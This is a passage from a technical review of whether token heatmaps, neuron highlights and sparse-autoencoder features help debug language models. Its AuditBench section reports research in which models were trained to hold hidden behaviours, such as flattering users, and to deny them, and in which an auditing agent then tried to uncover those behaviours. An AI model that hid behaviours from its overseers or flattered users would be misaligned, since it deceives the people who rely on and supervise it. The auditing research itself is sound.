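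The tasks were in English and had only two classes. Each figure comes from a single training run, so a difference of a few hundredths between two methods could be chance. The gap between 0.99 and 0.29 is too large and too consistent across datasets to be chance, but the ranking of the methods could easily be different on other networks, as it was between BERT and the LSTM.

The planted shortcuts also predicted the label perfectly, unlike most real ones. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) planted weaker shortcuts in Yelp reviews and scored the planted words with SHAP, a method that averages a token's effect over many combinations of the other tokens. The scores fell as the link between word and label weakened. A faithful method should behave this way, but lower scores make a weak shortcut harder to tell from the ordinary words around it.

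Most importantly, Bastings and colleagues could rank the methods only because they knew which tokens to look for, and a developer with a real classifier doesn't. They propose that the developer guess the type of shortcut, plant a similar one in a copy of the training data, train the same kind of network on it, and see which method finds the shortcut. The developer can then apply that method to the original classifier. This is sensible, and much safer than choosing the heatmap that looks best, but the developer must already suspect a particular type of shortcut.

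### Shortcuts nobody suspects

A developer who doesn't already suspect a shortcut has to come across a text that contains it before a heatmap can reveal it. In *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) created a natural-looking shortcut by removing every negative SST example that contained the word "movie". A classifier trained on the remaining data had an accuracy of 47.5% on test sentences with that word, which is about chance. Integrated gradients made the problem easy to notice in those sentences, but they made up less than 3.3% of the data. A developer who inspected 20 random heatmaps would have at least an even chance of seeing none of them. Idahl and colleagues point out that many evaluations avoid this difficulty by showing people only the affected examples.

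Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined unsuspected shortcuts directly, though with images instead of text. They trained networks to judge bone age or knee arthritis from X-rays, or to recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they marked one class with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on the mark if adding it to other images switched the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

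They then compared saliency maps using a measure of visual similarity on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. These are the results for plain gradient maps and the hospital tag:

| Comparison | Bone age | Knee | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged image, network that relies on the tag: similarity to a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Tagged image, normal network: similarity to a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
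| Untagged image: similarity between the maps of the two networks | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

The first row is fairly encouraging for someone who already suspects the tag and tests an image that contains it. The second row is discouraging because the maps also highlighted the tag in networks that ignored it. With dogs, they highlighted it more strongly in those networks than in the one that relied on it, so a highlighted tag is by itself weak evidence that a network relies on the tag.

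The last row represents a user who has never seen a tagged image. The two networks' maps differed, but the images had no tags to highlight, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that such differences don't reliably reveal the shortcut. None of the methods worked reliably for the blurred background, even when the user knew about it. In a study with 200 participants, those who had not been told about possible shortcuts did not conclusively reject the faulty networks with any type of explanation.

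The exact numbers may not apply to text, where a planted word is a separate unit that can be much brighter than its neighbours. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also disagrees with the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective for unknown shortcuts. However, it evaluates them by comparing networks with and without the shortcut, and a developer usually has one network and doesn't know which kind it is.

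For text, the best evidence that saliency can reveal something unexpected comes from combining many heatmaps. Pezeshkpour and colleagues collected the highest-scoring tokens from tweets that a hate-speech classifier got wrong. After they set aside known offensive words, the list included "you", "the", the @ sign, the colon and the ampersand. Masking each of these tokens changed between 7.1% and 13.6% of the classifier's predictions, while masking a random token changed 1.8%.

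A heatmap can't colour a word that isn't in the text, so they also tried searching the training data. Their method retrieves the training examples that most influenced a prediction, or those most similar to the text, and looks for important words in them. One version found "dragon" or "lizard" in 99% of cases. The method needs the training data, which developers who use somebody else's language model often don't have.

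### Planted shortcuts in generative models

BERT and LSTM classifiers are now old, and few researchers have repeated the experiment on models that generate text. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, did so with GPT-2, which they trained to answer A for a negative film review and B for a positive one. Their shortcut looks natural because it uses real actors' names, one that appears only in positive reviews and another that appears only in negative ones.

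The model learned the shortcut from very few examples. When the names appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews, swapping in the misleading actor lowered accuracy from 84% to 54% on positive reviews and from 70% to 33% on negative ones. At 1%, the model got every review with the misleading actor wrong. A shortcut this rare would almost never appear in a random sample of heatmaps.

Eshuijs and colleagues compared integrated gradients and LIME with a new method based on attention heads. For each head that pushes the answer strongly towards one label, the new method multiplies the head's attention weight on a token by what the head would add to the answer from that token's vector:

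scoreᵢ = Σₕ aₕᵢ · Δ(xᵢWₕ)

Here aₕᵢ is the attention weight, xᵢ is the token's hidden state, Wₕ is the head's learned transformation, and Δ measures the push towards one letter over the other.

The test was whether each method gave higher scores to a shortcut name than to a random name in the same place. The new method and LIME separated the two better than integrated gradients did. The new method also left a wider gap between the scores, which would make it easier for a developer to choose a cut-off. It ran the model once, compared with 3,000 times for LIME.

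To check causation, Eshuijs and colleagues then switched off the heads that the method had picked out. This reduced the average harm from a misleading name from 30 percentage points to 6 and changed accuracy on reviews with their original names by less than one point, so these heads carried most of the shortcut. The test favoured the method, though, because they had designed the method after studying how GPT-2 processed these same names. They warn that it could highlight a final full stop if the model had gathered information from the whole sentence there. They also didn't test gradient norm, so its success on BERT remains unconfirmed for GPT-2.

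Shortcuts can also be planted in the prompt rather than the training data. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023), language models used trigger words planted in a prompt's worked examples as shortcuts. A simplified version of LIME, which masks each word in turn and measures the change in performance, showed promise for detecting the triggers.

Heatmaps can also be tested on grammar, where the rules indicate which word should matter. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb should depend on "keys", so a faithful heatmap for "are" should highlight "keys". *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) provides a dataset of this type and extends one saliency method to Llama models. It is less certain which word the model relies on than with a planted shortcut, because the model might get the verb right for some other reason.

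The methods can rank quite differently on tests without a known answer. *Noiser* (2025) computed faithfulness scores for ten methods on six open generative models. In one task, LIME averaged 0.48, far below gradient times input at 2.40 and integrated gradients at 2.25, although LIME had done better than both on BERT's single-token shortcuts. This is only a weak reason to reject LIME, because the test measures something different from the shortcut tests. Several methods also have the same scores, to four decimal places, for two different Gemma models, which looks like a copying error.

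*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that noise can build up when a method computes scores over many generated tokens. According to *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026), the meaning of a score also depends on whether the method treats earlier generated tokens as causes or as part of the output to explain.

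*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest recent equivalent to an unsuspected shortcut in a large model. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a particular country, and not to admit to it. An AI agent that wasn't told which behaviour to look for then investigated each model and made ten guesses.

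The agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% by using a second model to write many different openings for the target model to continue, without looking inside the target. Tools that read or changed the target's activations helped with some of the models that were easier to investigate, but none matched the best text-only tools. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't include token heatmaps, and a behaviour such as flattery needn't depend on any particular word that a heatmap could highlight.

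## Token heatmaps applied to failures of current language models

A film-review classifier has a single output, so its heatmap can only be about that output. A language model that writes an answer has an output at every step. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) describes each step as a classification over the whole vocabulary, with an input that grows by one token each time. With P tokens in the prompt and Y in the answer, there are

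P·Y + Y(Y − 1)/2

pairs of an output token and an earlier token that could have influenced it, and each pair has its own saliency score. A 100-token prompt and a 50-token answer already give 6,225 scores.

A developer usually picks one output token to explain, because there are too many to inspect them all. They must also decide which earlier tokens can receive a score and which other token to compare the output token with. These choices can change the heatmap completely.

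### Prompt or earlier output?

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive a score, the heatmap for "noir" is brightest on "Le chien est", because those words help to predict what comes next. If only the prompt can receive scores, the brightest word is "black", although the French words are still part of the model's input. Both heatmaps are correct, but only the second helps a developer find the English word that "noir" translates.

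The same paper used integrated gradients to measure how much of the score goes to the model's own earlier output, testing a small open model, OLMoE-1B-7B, on 120 factual questions. Earlier output received 29% of the total absolute score, slightly more than the question's 25%. Another 36% went to the chat template's markers, much of it to the first token, which was an attention sink. When only the prompt could receive scores, about half of the five highest-scoring prompt tokens changed. A developer therefore can't get a prompt-only heatmap by hiding the output scores in a full one.

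Suppose a model includes an invented fact in its summary of a document, and the heatmap for that fact is bright on the summary's previous words and dim on the document. The previous words may well have made the next one likely, but a misleading passage in the document could still have influenced it. Concluding that the document played no part is a mistake the paper calls the self-attribution fallacy, and it can send debugging in the wrong direction. To check for the document's influence, the developer has to compute the scores again for the document alone.

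### Why this word and not another?

GPT-2 continued "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) point out that an ordinary heatmap usually gives the highest score to the last word before the output, here "from". That word matters because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing". But "crying" would fit just as well after "from", so the heatmap doesn't explain why the model predicted "barking".

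Their solution is to explain the difference between two candidates. For gradient times input, the contrastive score of token i is

sᵢ = xᵢ · ∂(ℓ(barking) − ℓ(crying))/∂xᵢ

where xᵢ is the token's embedding and ℓ is a candidate's logit, the raw score that the model later converts into a probability. Evidence that supports both candidates equally cancels out. In an invented example, "from" adds 3 to both logits, while "dog" adds 1 to "barking" and 0.1 to "crying". The ordinary scores are 3 for "from" and 1 for "dog", and the contrastive scores are 0 and 0.9. In the real heatmaps, "dog" stood out when the alternative was "crying", and "stop" stood out when it was "walking".

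Contrasting two tokens also removes the need to choose between explaining a logit and explaining a log-probability, because the difference between two tokens' logits equals the difference between their log-probabilities. For a single token in the OLMoE experiment, the two options gave rankings of the prompt tokens that agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.57.

Yin and Neubig tested whether contrastive heatmaps help people predict a model's output. Ten graduate students saw a text and two possible next words, and guessed which one GPT-2 had favoured. They were right 61.4% of the time without a heatmap, 64.0% with gradient times input, and 65.6% with its contrastive version. The gain was similarly small when GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word, which is the case that matters most for debugging. Accuracy in those cases was 48.3% without a heatmap and 52.3% with the best of the four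 types tested, both close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### Locating the first wrong token

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies contrastive heatmaps to errors that models newer than GPT-2 made on standard benchmarks. These errors are harder to analyze than a sentence with two obvious candidates, because someone first has to work out which token was wrong.

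Four language models (GPT-5.2, gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2 Thinking) each proposed the earliest token at which an answer went wrong, and people checked the cases where at least two agreed. On three of the benchmarks, two models chose exactly the same token in 56% to 74% of cases, and tokens no more than three places apart in 87% to 89%. People approved most of these proposals. Three places is close enough for someone reading the answer, but a heatmap explains one exact position, so a small error can produce a heatmap of a different decision.

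Next they looked for a better token for the same position, first among the failing model's ten most probable candidates, then among those of a larger model from the same family. As a last resort, they chose one by hand. Substituting the replacement for the wrong token had to return the model to a correct path. This substitution is the same kind of edit as forcing "dark" in Seq2Seq-Vis. The wrong token's logit also had to be more than 1 higher than the replacement's, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as probable.

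| Benchmark | Task | Failing model | Failures | Share with a usable pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | Qwen3-0.6B | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Long tasks with tools | Qwen3-4B | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Maths problems | Qwen3-0.6B | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | Qwen3-0.6B | 270 | 19.6% |

Tan and colleagues excluded about four fifths of the failures before drawing any heatmaps. On IFEval and GAIA2, the main reason was that no single replacement corrected the answer, which ruled out about two thirds of the failures. For example, an answer that is too short may have no single wrong word to replace. They chose this strict rule to get clear cases, but a looser one might also work. When they tried other plausible replacements for 12 failures, on average 7.5 of the ten tokens that most favoured the error stayed the same.

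### How often the heatmap was informative

To compute the scores, Tan and colleagues used AttnLRP, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the difference

Δℓ = ℓ(wrong token) − ℓ(better token)

and divides it among the hidden states of the previous layer according to their estimated contributions. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the input tokens. Red tokens favoured the error, and blue tokens favoured the replacement. The colour scale leaves out special tokens such as the start marker, because attention sinks would otherwise make everything else look pale.

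The heatmap alone showed a recognisable reason for the error in most of the usable cases from IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, but in a much smaller share of those from MATH. A more detailed analysis covers 57 cases from IFEval, EvalPlus and MATH, and the heatmap gave a clue in 34 of them (60%). These 57 may be a subset, because the percentages in the table imply about 145 usable cases for those three benchmarks. If 60% held for every usable case, the heatmap would have been informative for roughly one in eight of all the failures collected.

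The most common pattern was a relevant token with too little influence. One prompt asked for a Japan itinerary in a Shakespearean style and banned commas. Qwen3-0.6B began "In the land of thy golden halls" and then wrote a comma, where "and" would have been a better choice. The answer shows that the model broke the rule, and the heatmap also shows whether the rule counted against the comma too weakly or not at all. In Qwen3-0.6B, the word "commas" had no negative score, so it had not counted against the comma. In the larger Qwen3-4B, its score was clearly negative.

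In a comparison of methods on the same example, AttnLRP gave high importance to "not allowed" and "commas" in this prompt. Both descriptions can be true if the scores were positive, which would mean that the ban made a comma more likely. Tan and colleagues don't draw that conclusion, but a developer could test it by asking for full stops as the only punctuation and running the model again.

### When the heatmap gave no clue

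Another prompt was a request for two names for a new tonic, in double angle brackets, with an instruction to repeat the request word for word before answering. Qwen3-0.6B repeated the request correctly, but then began its answer with "First" instead of the required "<<".

In the heatmap, "First" in the prompt was strongly red, while the tokens for "<<" and "brackets" were blue. The heatmap therefore showed evidence for both "First" and "<<", but not why the wrong output, "First", was so strongly favored. The logit difference was 5.25, which makes "First" about 190 times as probable as "<<".

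Tan and colleagues then drew an attribution graph, which follows the scores through the layers instead of showing only their totals at the input. At layer 16, the support for "<<" jumped from 6.7 to 14.0 and overtook the support for "First". Large contributions from "First" at layers 18, 20 and 23 then reversed the result. This account of where the error arose is more precise, but they didn't test it by altering those layers.

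A simpler explanation is that the model may just have carried on copying the prompt, where "First" is the word that follows the request. The red "First" fits this explanation, so another developer might have called the heatmap informative. The labels depend a good deal on who assigns them. Two annotators judged whether the heatmap, the graph or neither explained each failure. Before discussing their criteria, they agreed in 71% of IFEval cases, 50% of MATH cases and 47% of EvalPlus cases. After the discussion, they agreed in 88% of 34 EvalPlus cases.

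Calculation errors are harder to explain. In one MATH case, the model wrote that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4, then gave the next digit as 0 instead of 1 (the correct value is about 1.415). Neither the heatmap nor the graph explained this error. Even a perfect token heatmap might only highlight 1.0175 and 20, because the mistake lies in what the model did with those numbers.

### Do the highlighted tokens matter?

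Tan and colleagues also masked the highest-scoring tokens one after another in 60 failures, until the wrong token was no longer the model's most probable one. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP and 3.7 with a plain gradient method. AttnLRP succeeded in every case, but the gradient method did not succeed in 3.3% of them.

That is good evidence that AttnLRP finds influential tokens more efficiently than the gradient, but weaker evidence that the heatmaps explain errors. Masking can damage a sentence enough to change the output for unrelated reasons, and the comparison doesn't include randomly chosen tokens. The test also counts any change from the wrong token as a fix, even if the new token is wrong too. Still, the 100% success rate alongside so many unexplained failures suggests that a heatmap can identify influential tokens without helping a person understand what went wrong.

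Larger Qwen3 models corrected most of the IFEval errors, and the heatmap scores of the instruction, the rest of the request and the answer so far all became more negative. Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that the larger models improved for the right reasons. But part of the change is arithmetic, because the scores roughly add up to the logit difference and their total has to fall once a model favours the better token.

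All the models in the study were small, with at most about 8 billion parameters, and they wrote most of their answers without the step-by-step reasoning that many current models write first. Turning on reasoning for 21 IFEval cases left 16 of the annotations unchanged. Most of the others involved a different wrong token or replacement.

### Did the answer come from the document?

Developers often give a model a document and ask questions about it. If an answer is wrong, they need to know whether the model took it from the document or from what it learned in training. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) creates cases where the answer's source is known, much as Bastings and colleagues did with planted shortcuts.

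They first asked each model a question without a passage, then supplied one that contradicted the model's answer, such as a passage that placed the headquarters of the Welsh football club Newport County in Ankara. A model that now answered "Ankara" must have taken it from the passage, so a good heatmap should highlight that word. They tested GPT2-XL, two Pythia models and two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on four sets of questions.

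| Method | How it scores a token | Reciprocal rank of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | Drop in the answer's logit when a padding token replaces it | 0.175 |
| Integrated gradients | Average gradient on the way from padding to the real text | 0.310 |
| Attention | Weight from one influential head in the last layer | 0.147 |
| MechLight | Weight from the head, in any layer, that most favours the answer over its rival | 0.345 |

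The reciprocal rank is 1 if the answer token has the highest score, 1/2 if it has the second highest, and so on. The figures are for a single contradictory passage and are medians across models and datasets, except the figure for attention, which is a mean. Integrated gradients and MechLight, which Sun and colleagues designed, did best. A value near 0.33 could mean that the answer token consistently ranks third, or that it ranks first in a third of the texts and very low in the rest.

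To see what goes wrong, they examined 50 failures from each dataset. They counted a failure when the model copied its answer from the passage but none of the five highest-scoring tokens matched that answer. They don't report how often this happened overall, only where the highlights fell instead:

| Dataset | Passage length | Generic words or punctuation | Neighbouring names or descriptions | Words in the question |
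|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Capital | Short | About a third | – | About half |
| CounterFact | Short | About a third | – | About a quarter |
| ConflictQA | Long | – | About half | About half |
| Fakepedia | Long | – | About a third | About a quarter |

In one ConflictQA example, the question was who directed *Act One*, and the passage called Dore Schary a "veteran producer and studio head". The model copied Schary's name from the passage, but the heatmap highlighted nearby words instead of the name.

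Some of these failures may be less serious than they look. A model has to use both the question and the name of its subject to answer correctly from the passage, so a faithful heatmap could reasonably highlight those words too. Highlights on "The" or a full stop are harder to justify. A developer who knows that an answer came from a passage can find it there with an ordinary text search.

A heatmap would be more valuable for checking whether the model used the passage at all, but the methods did worst at this. Sun and colleagues measured how much the five highest scores in the passage reduced uncertainty about the source. Feature ablation removed about 20% of it and MechLight about 17%, while integrated gradients and attention removed only about 9%. Integrated gradients could often point near the right word once the source was known, but it did little to identify the source.

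When two passages contradicted each other, the scores also depended on the passages' order. In long texts, feature ablation and integrated gradients tended to favour the second passage even when the answer came from the first. Attention and MechLight tended to do the opposite. The same biases appeared after Sun and colleagues swapped the passages. A developer can also swap the passages, and has reason to distrust a highlight that stays in the same position when the answer's source has moved.

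General tests of faithfulness didn't reveal these weaknesses. Jingyi Sun's thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, stresses that highlights can score well on such tests and still be poor indicators of context use. For instance, one test removes the highest-scoring tokens and measures how much the answer's probability falls. Attention did best of the four methods on this test in Qwen2.5-7B with a single passage. But a method can score well by highlighting any influential tokens, including words in the question, so the test can't show which source the model used.

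### TokenScope: uncertainty and alternatives beside attention

*TokenScope* (Esmaeili, 2026) presents an interactive, open-source tool for this kind of debugging, aimed mainly at models that write code. The tool colours each generated token by the probability the model gave it. Clicking on a token shows the most probable alternatives, several measures of uncertainty, and the attention weights to and from other tokens.

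The measures answer slightly different questions. Margin confidence is the gap between the two most probable tokens. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary:

H = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

Here p(v) is the probability of token v. In an invented example, a model writes two tokens, each with a probability of 0.5:

| Probabilities of the other candidates | Margin | Entropy |
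|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.20 | 1.03 |
| 0.01 each for fifty tokens | 0.49 | 2.65 |

Both tokens would have the same colour, even though the first has a strong alternative worth trying and the second has higher entropy but no obvious replacement.

TokenScope lets the user replace a token with one of the alternatives, or with any other text, and have the model continue from there. It keeps the old and new versions as branches of a tree. In the demonstration, a small Qwen model writes a sorting function, and the user changes "return" to "print" to see how the rest of the code changes. TokenScope can also average its measures over an expression, a line or a block of Python code.

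This combines several steps that Tan and colleagues carried out separately, including searching for a replacement and checking that it works. But it doesn't compute contrastive saliency, and its attention view has the same limits as other attention heatmaps. The uncertainty colours can also miss a confident mistake. The wrong "First" was about 190 times as probable as the correct token, so it could easily look safe.

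TokenScope needs access to token probabilities and attention weights, which rules out many commercial models. Esmaeili reports no user study or measurement of whether the tool helps people find more bugs or work faster. A useful experiment would give programmers the same faulty code with and without the attention view, because the list of alternative tokens and the option to replace a token might account for most of any benefit.

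## Neuron and feature highlights that mislead

Some highlights are based on a value inside the network rather than an output. A researcher picks one of the numbers that a model computes, searches a large collection of text for the places where it is highest, and highlights the tokens or sentences found there. If these have something in common, the researcher may naturally conclude that the model has learned to detect it. For example, a developer could use this method to look for the part of a model that reacts to insults.

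The resulting lists are often convincing, but researchers have obtained equally convincing ones from randomly chosen directions and from untrained networks.

### Neuron 221 of BERT

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through an unmodified BERT model. BERT puts a marker at the start of every input, and they used the marker's final hidden state, which consists of 768 numbers they call neurons, as a summary of the sentence.

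For neuron 221, the sentences with the highest values depended on the dataset:

| Dataset | Sentences searched | What the top examples had in common |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | 164,246 | They asked about the meaning of a song, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton |
| Wikipedia passages for question answering | 58,645 | They began with a date, such as 16 June 2006, and described an event |
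| Novels | 198,085 | Somebody took out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie |

Bolukbasi and colleagues don't name the third pattern, but all three of their printed examples fit this description. Someone who had searched only the Quora questions could reasonably have concluded that neuron 221 responds to song titles.

To find out how common this was, they prepared sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top-scoring sentences for a neuron, the top-scoring sentences along a random direction (a random mixture of all 768 neurons), or random sentences. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set, knowing which dataset it came from but not whether its sentences were top-scoring or random.

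| Type of set | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top sentences along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The gap between 80% and 14% is too large to be chance, even with so few sets, so the patterns weren't simply imaginary. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, and those patterns covered about as many of the ten sentences, an average of 6.9 for random directions and 6.8 for neurons. A clear pattern in a neuron's top sentences is therefore very weak evidence that BERT uses that neuron to detect anything in particular. Each neuron also had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets, whereas a neuron that detected a single concept should have had about one.

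### Where the patterns came from

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes for the mistake that came from reading lists of sentences. The first is that each dataset covers only a narrow part of the language. A UMAP plot of the sentence vectors supported this explanation by showing the four datasets as separate clusters. UMAP can make groups look more separate than they are, so the team also trained a linear classifier on all 768 dimensions of the vectors, and it could easily tell most of the datasets apart.

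If the datasets occupy different regions, the sentences farthest in a given direction will differ in kind between datasets. Searching all the datasets together might not reveal this. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top-ten values for the same neuron in two datasets, the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, a combined top-ten list would contain sentences from only one dataset, so the pattern from the other would be missing.

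The second cause is that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. The ten sentences farthest along any direction are therefore often close to one another, so they often share a topic or style even if the direction doesn't represent a concept. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested this by comparing the distances among the top sentences with the distances from each one to its nearest neighbours. The overlap between the two sets of distances, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.026 for sets of sentences with a pattern and 0.010 for sets without one. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0004), but both overlaps are tiny. The 82% for random directions is better evidence for this explanation, because there is no reason to expect a random direction to line up with a concept.

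A few unusual sentences also appeared in the top ten for many neurons. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and the 1% of Quora questions farthest from the others filled 48% of all top-ten places. These outliers don't fully explain the illusion, which persisted after Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most distant 10%.

The third cause is that people see patterns too readily. One annotator reported 40 patterns in 25 sets, while another reported 23 in 40.

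Some of BERT's neurons do have a consistent meaning across datasets, but a top-ten list is a poor way to find them. Bolukbasi and colleagues also sorted the sentences into five groups by a neuron's value and counted how often each of 915 common tokens occurred in each group. For 1.6% of the pairs of a neuron and a token, the token became steadily more common from the lowest group to the highest in all four datasets, or steadily less common in all four. Given how often such trends occurred within each dataset, only about 0.06% of pairs would show this agreement if the datasets had nothing in common.

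A developer can guard against the illusion by checking several datasets, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend and *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) repeats. It also helps to read sentences that activate the neuron only moderately, and to list the top sentences for a few random directions. If those lists look just as coherent as the neuron's, the neuron's list is little evidence of what the neuron represents.

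### Replacing the weights with random ones

The random directions left BERT itself unchanged. The randomisation test replaces the model's learned weights with random ones, which should change the resulting picture. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues developed the test for image classifiers, where a saliency map colours pixels instead of tokens.

One version of the test randomised the network layer by layer, starting at the output. Another shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network had learned nothing about the real relationship between images and labels, so its maps should also look different from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

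| Method | What happened to the map |
|---|---|
| Gradient | It changed substantially |
| GradCAM, a coarse map from the last convolutional layer | It changed substantially |
| Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through the network | It hardly changed when the weights were random |
| Gradient times input and integrated gradients | It looked similar, but the signs were scrambled |

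Guided backpropagation produces sharp, attractive maps. Adebayo and colleagues found that these maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines in a picture without a neural network.

Gradient times input shows how a map can keep its shape after the model has lost everything it learned. In an invented example, an image has four pixels, two of them black:

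| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Gradient, trained network | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Gradient times input, trained network | 0 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Gradient, random network | −3 | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient times input, random network | 0 | −10 | 0 | 6 |

If the colour shows only the size of the score, both maps highlight pixels 2 and 4, because a black pixel scores 0 whatever the network computes. Separate colours for positive and negative scores would show that pixel 2's score has changed sign. Adebayo and colleagues found that the rank correlation between the original and randomised maps fell to zero almost immediately when they took the signs into account, but stayed much higher when they ignored them. The problem may be milder in text because token embeddings, unlike black pixels, aren't zero. But a token with an unusually long embedding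 could still get a high score from almost any set of weights.

### Does the test depend on the images?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, agree that nobody should debug a model with a method that ignores it. But they argue that the images in the original test made some methods seem to ignore the model.

One of the original datasets consisted of handwritten digits on an empty background, so a good map of a trained network should highlight the digit. A network with random weights can still preserve the outline of its input, so its map may highlight the digit too. The two maps would then match because of the image, even if the method depends on the weights.

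Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the correct map is known and differs from the outline of the whole image:

- **Half digits:** They deleted the bottom half of some digits, and the network had to recognise which images were incomplete.
- **Added shapes:** They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network had to name the addition and another had to name the digit.
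- **Paired photographs:** They put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label.

Guided backpropagation did well on all three. With the paired photographs, for example, it highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for a random one. The plain gradient also passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer either method.

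This is a convincing objection to rejecting guided backpropagation altogether, since a method that ignored the model could not have picked out the espresso. It is less convincing as a measure of how well the method works, because the evidence is mainly example maps that readers compare by eye, a practice Adebayo and colleagues had warned against. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that the test may be too easy to tell good methods apart.

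The same problem can arise with text. If "hate" is the only unusual word in a short review, a heatmap might highlight it for both a trained and a random classifier. A fairer test would use a text with several conspicuous words, only one of which should affect the output. The shortcuts that Bastings and colleagues planted meet this condition. Researchers can also use them to check whether a method finds the right token, which they can't do with the randomisation test.

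### A coloured grid from a random BERT

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found areas of the salmon's brain that seemed to react to the people's emotions, because it tested many points without correcting for the number of tests.

The paper produces a similar result with a language model. It runs 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT model with random weights and draws a grid with one cell for each pair of layer and principal component. It colours a cell if the cell's values correlate with the reviews' sentiment at p < 0.05. About one cell in twenty should pass that threshold by chance, so the grid contains coloured cells even though the model has learned nothing about sentiment. Correcting for the number of tests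 should remove them.

A simple classifier trained on the random model's hidden states also predicted sentiment better than chance, because a random network still passes on some information about which words are in a review, and words such as "awful" predict sentiment fairly well. Comparing the result with chance would make it look like a discovery. The right comparison is with the same measurement on a random network, and the paper argues that researchers should make it routinely.

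### Sparse autoencoders

Because neurons such as 221 seem to respond to many unrelated things, researchers have largely turned to a different unit, the features of a sparse autoencoder. The idea is that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, by giving each one its own direction and letting the directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to recover these directions. It approximates a hidden state x as

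x̂ = b + Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ

where each dⱼ is a learned direction, zⱼ is how strongly that direction is present, and b is a constant vector. There are many more directions than dimensions, but nearly all the zⱼ are zero for any one token. During training, the autoencoder adjusts its weights to make ‖x − x̂‖² small while using only a few directions at a time. A direction together with its zⱼ is called a feature.

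People usually examine a feature through a display that shows the passages with the highest zⱼ and colours the tokens where zⱼ is above zero. One feature from a trained model, for example, highlighted "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development.

An autoencoder can have hundreds of thousands of features, so researchers get a language model to describe them. To check a description, they mark tokens in some passages and ask a language model to judge, from the description alone, whether the marked tokens activate the feature. This check is called fuzzing. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

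### The same scores from random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the randomisation test to these scores. They used Pythia, a family of open models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained sparse autoencoders on five versions of each:

| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
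|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Randomised, embeddings kept | Learned | Random |
| Fully randomised | Random | Random |
| Step 0 | Starting values from before training | Starting values from before training |
| Control | A new random vector each time a token occurs | Learned |

In the two randomised versions, the weights in each matrix were drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix. This kept their overall size realistic, unlike those in the Step 0 version. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters then described and scored 100 features from each autoencoder.

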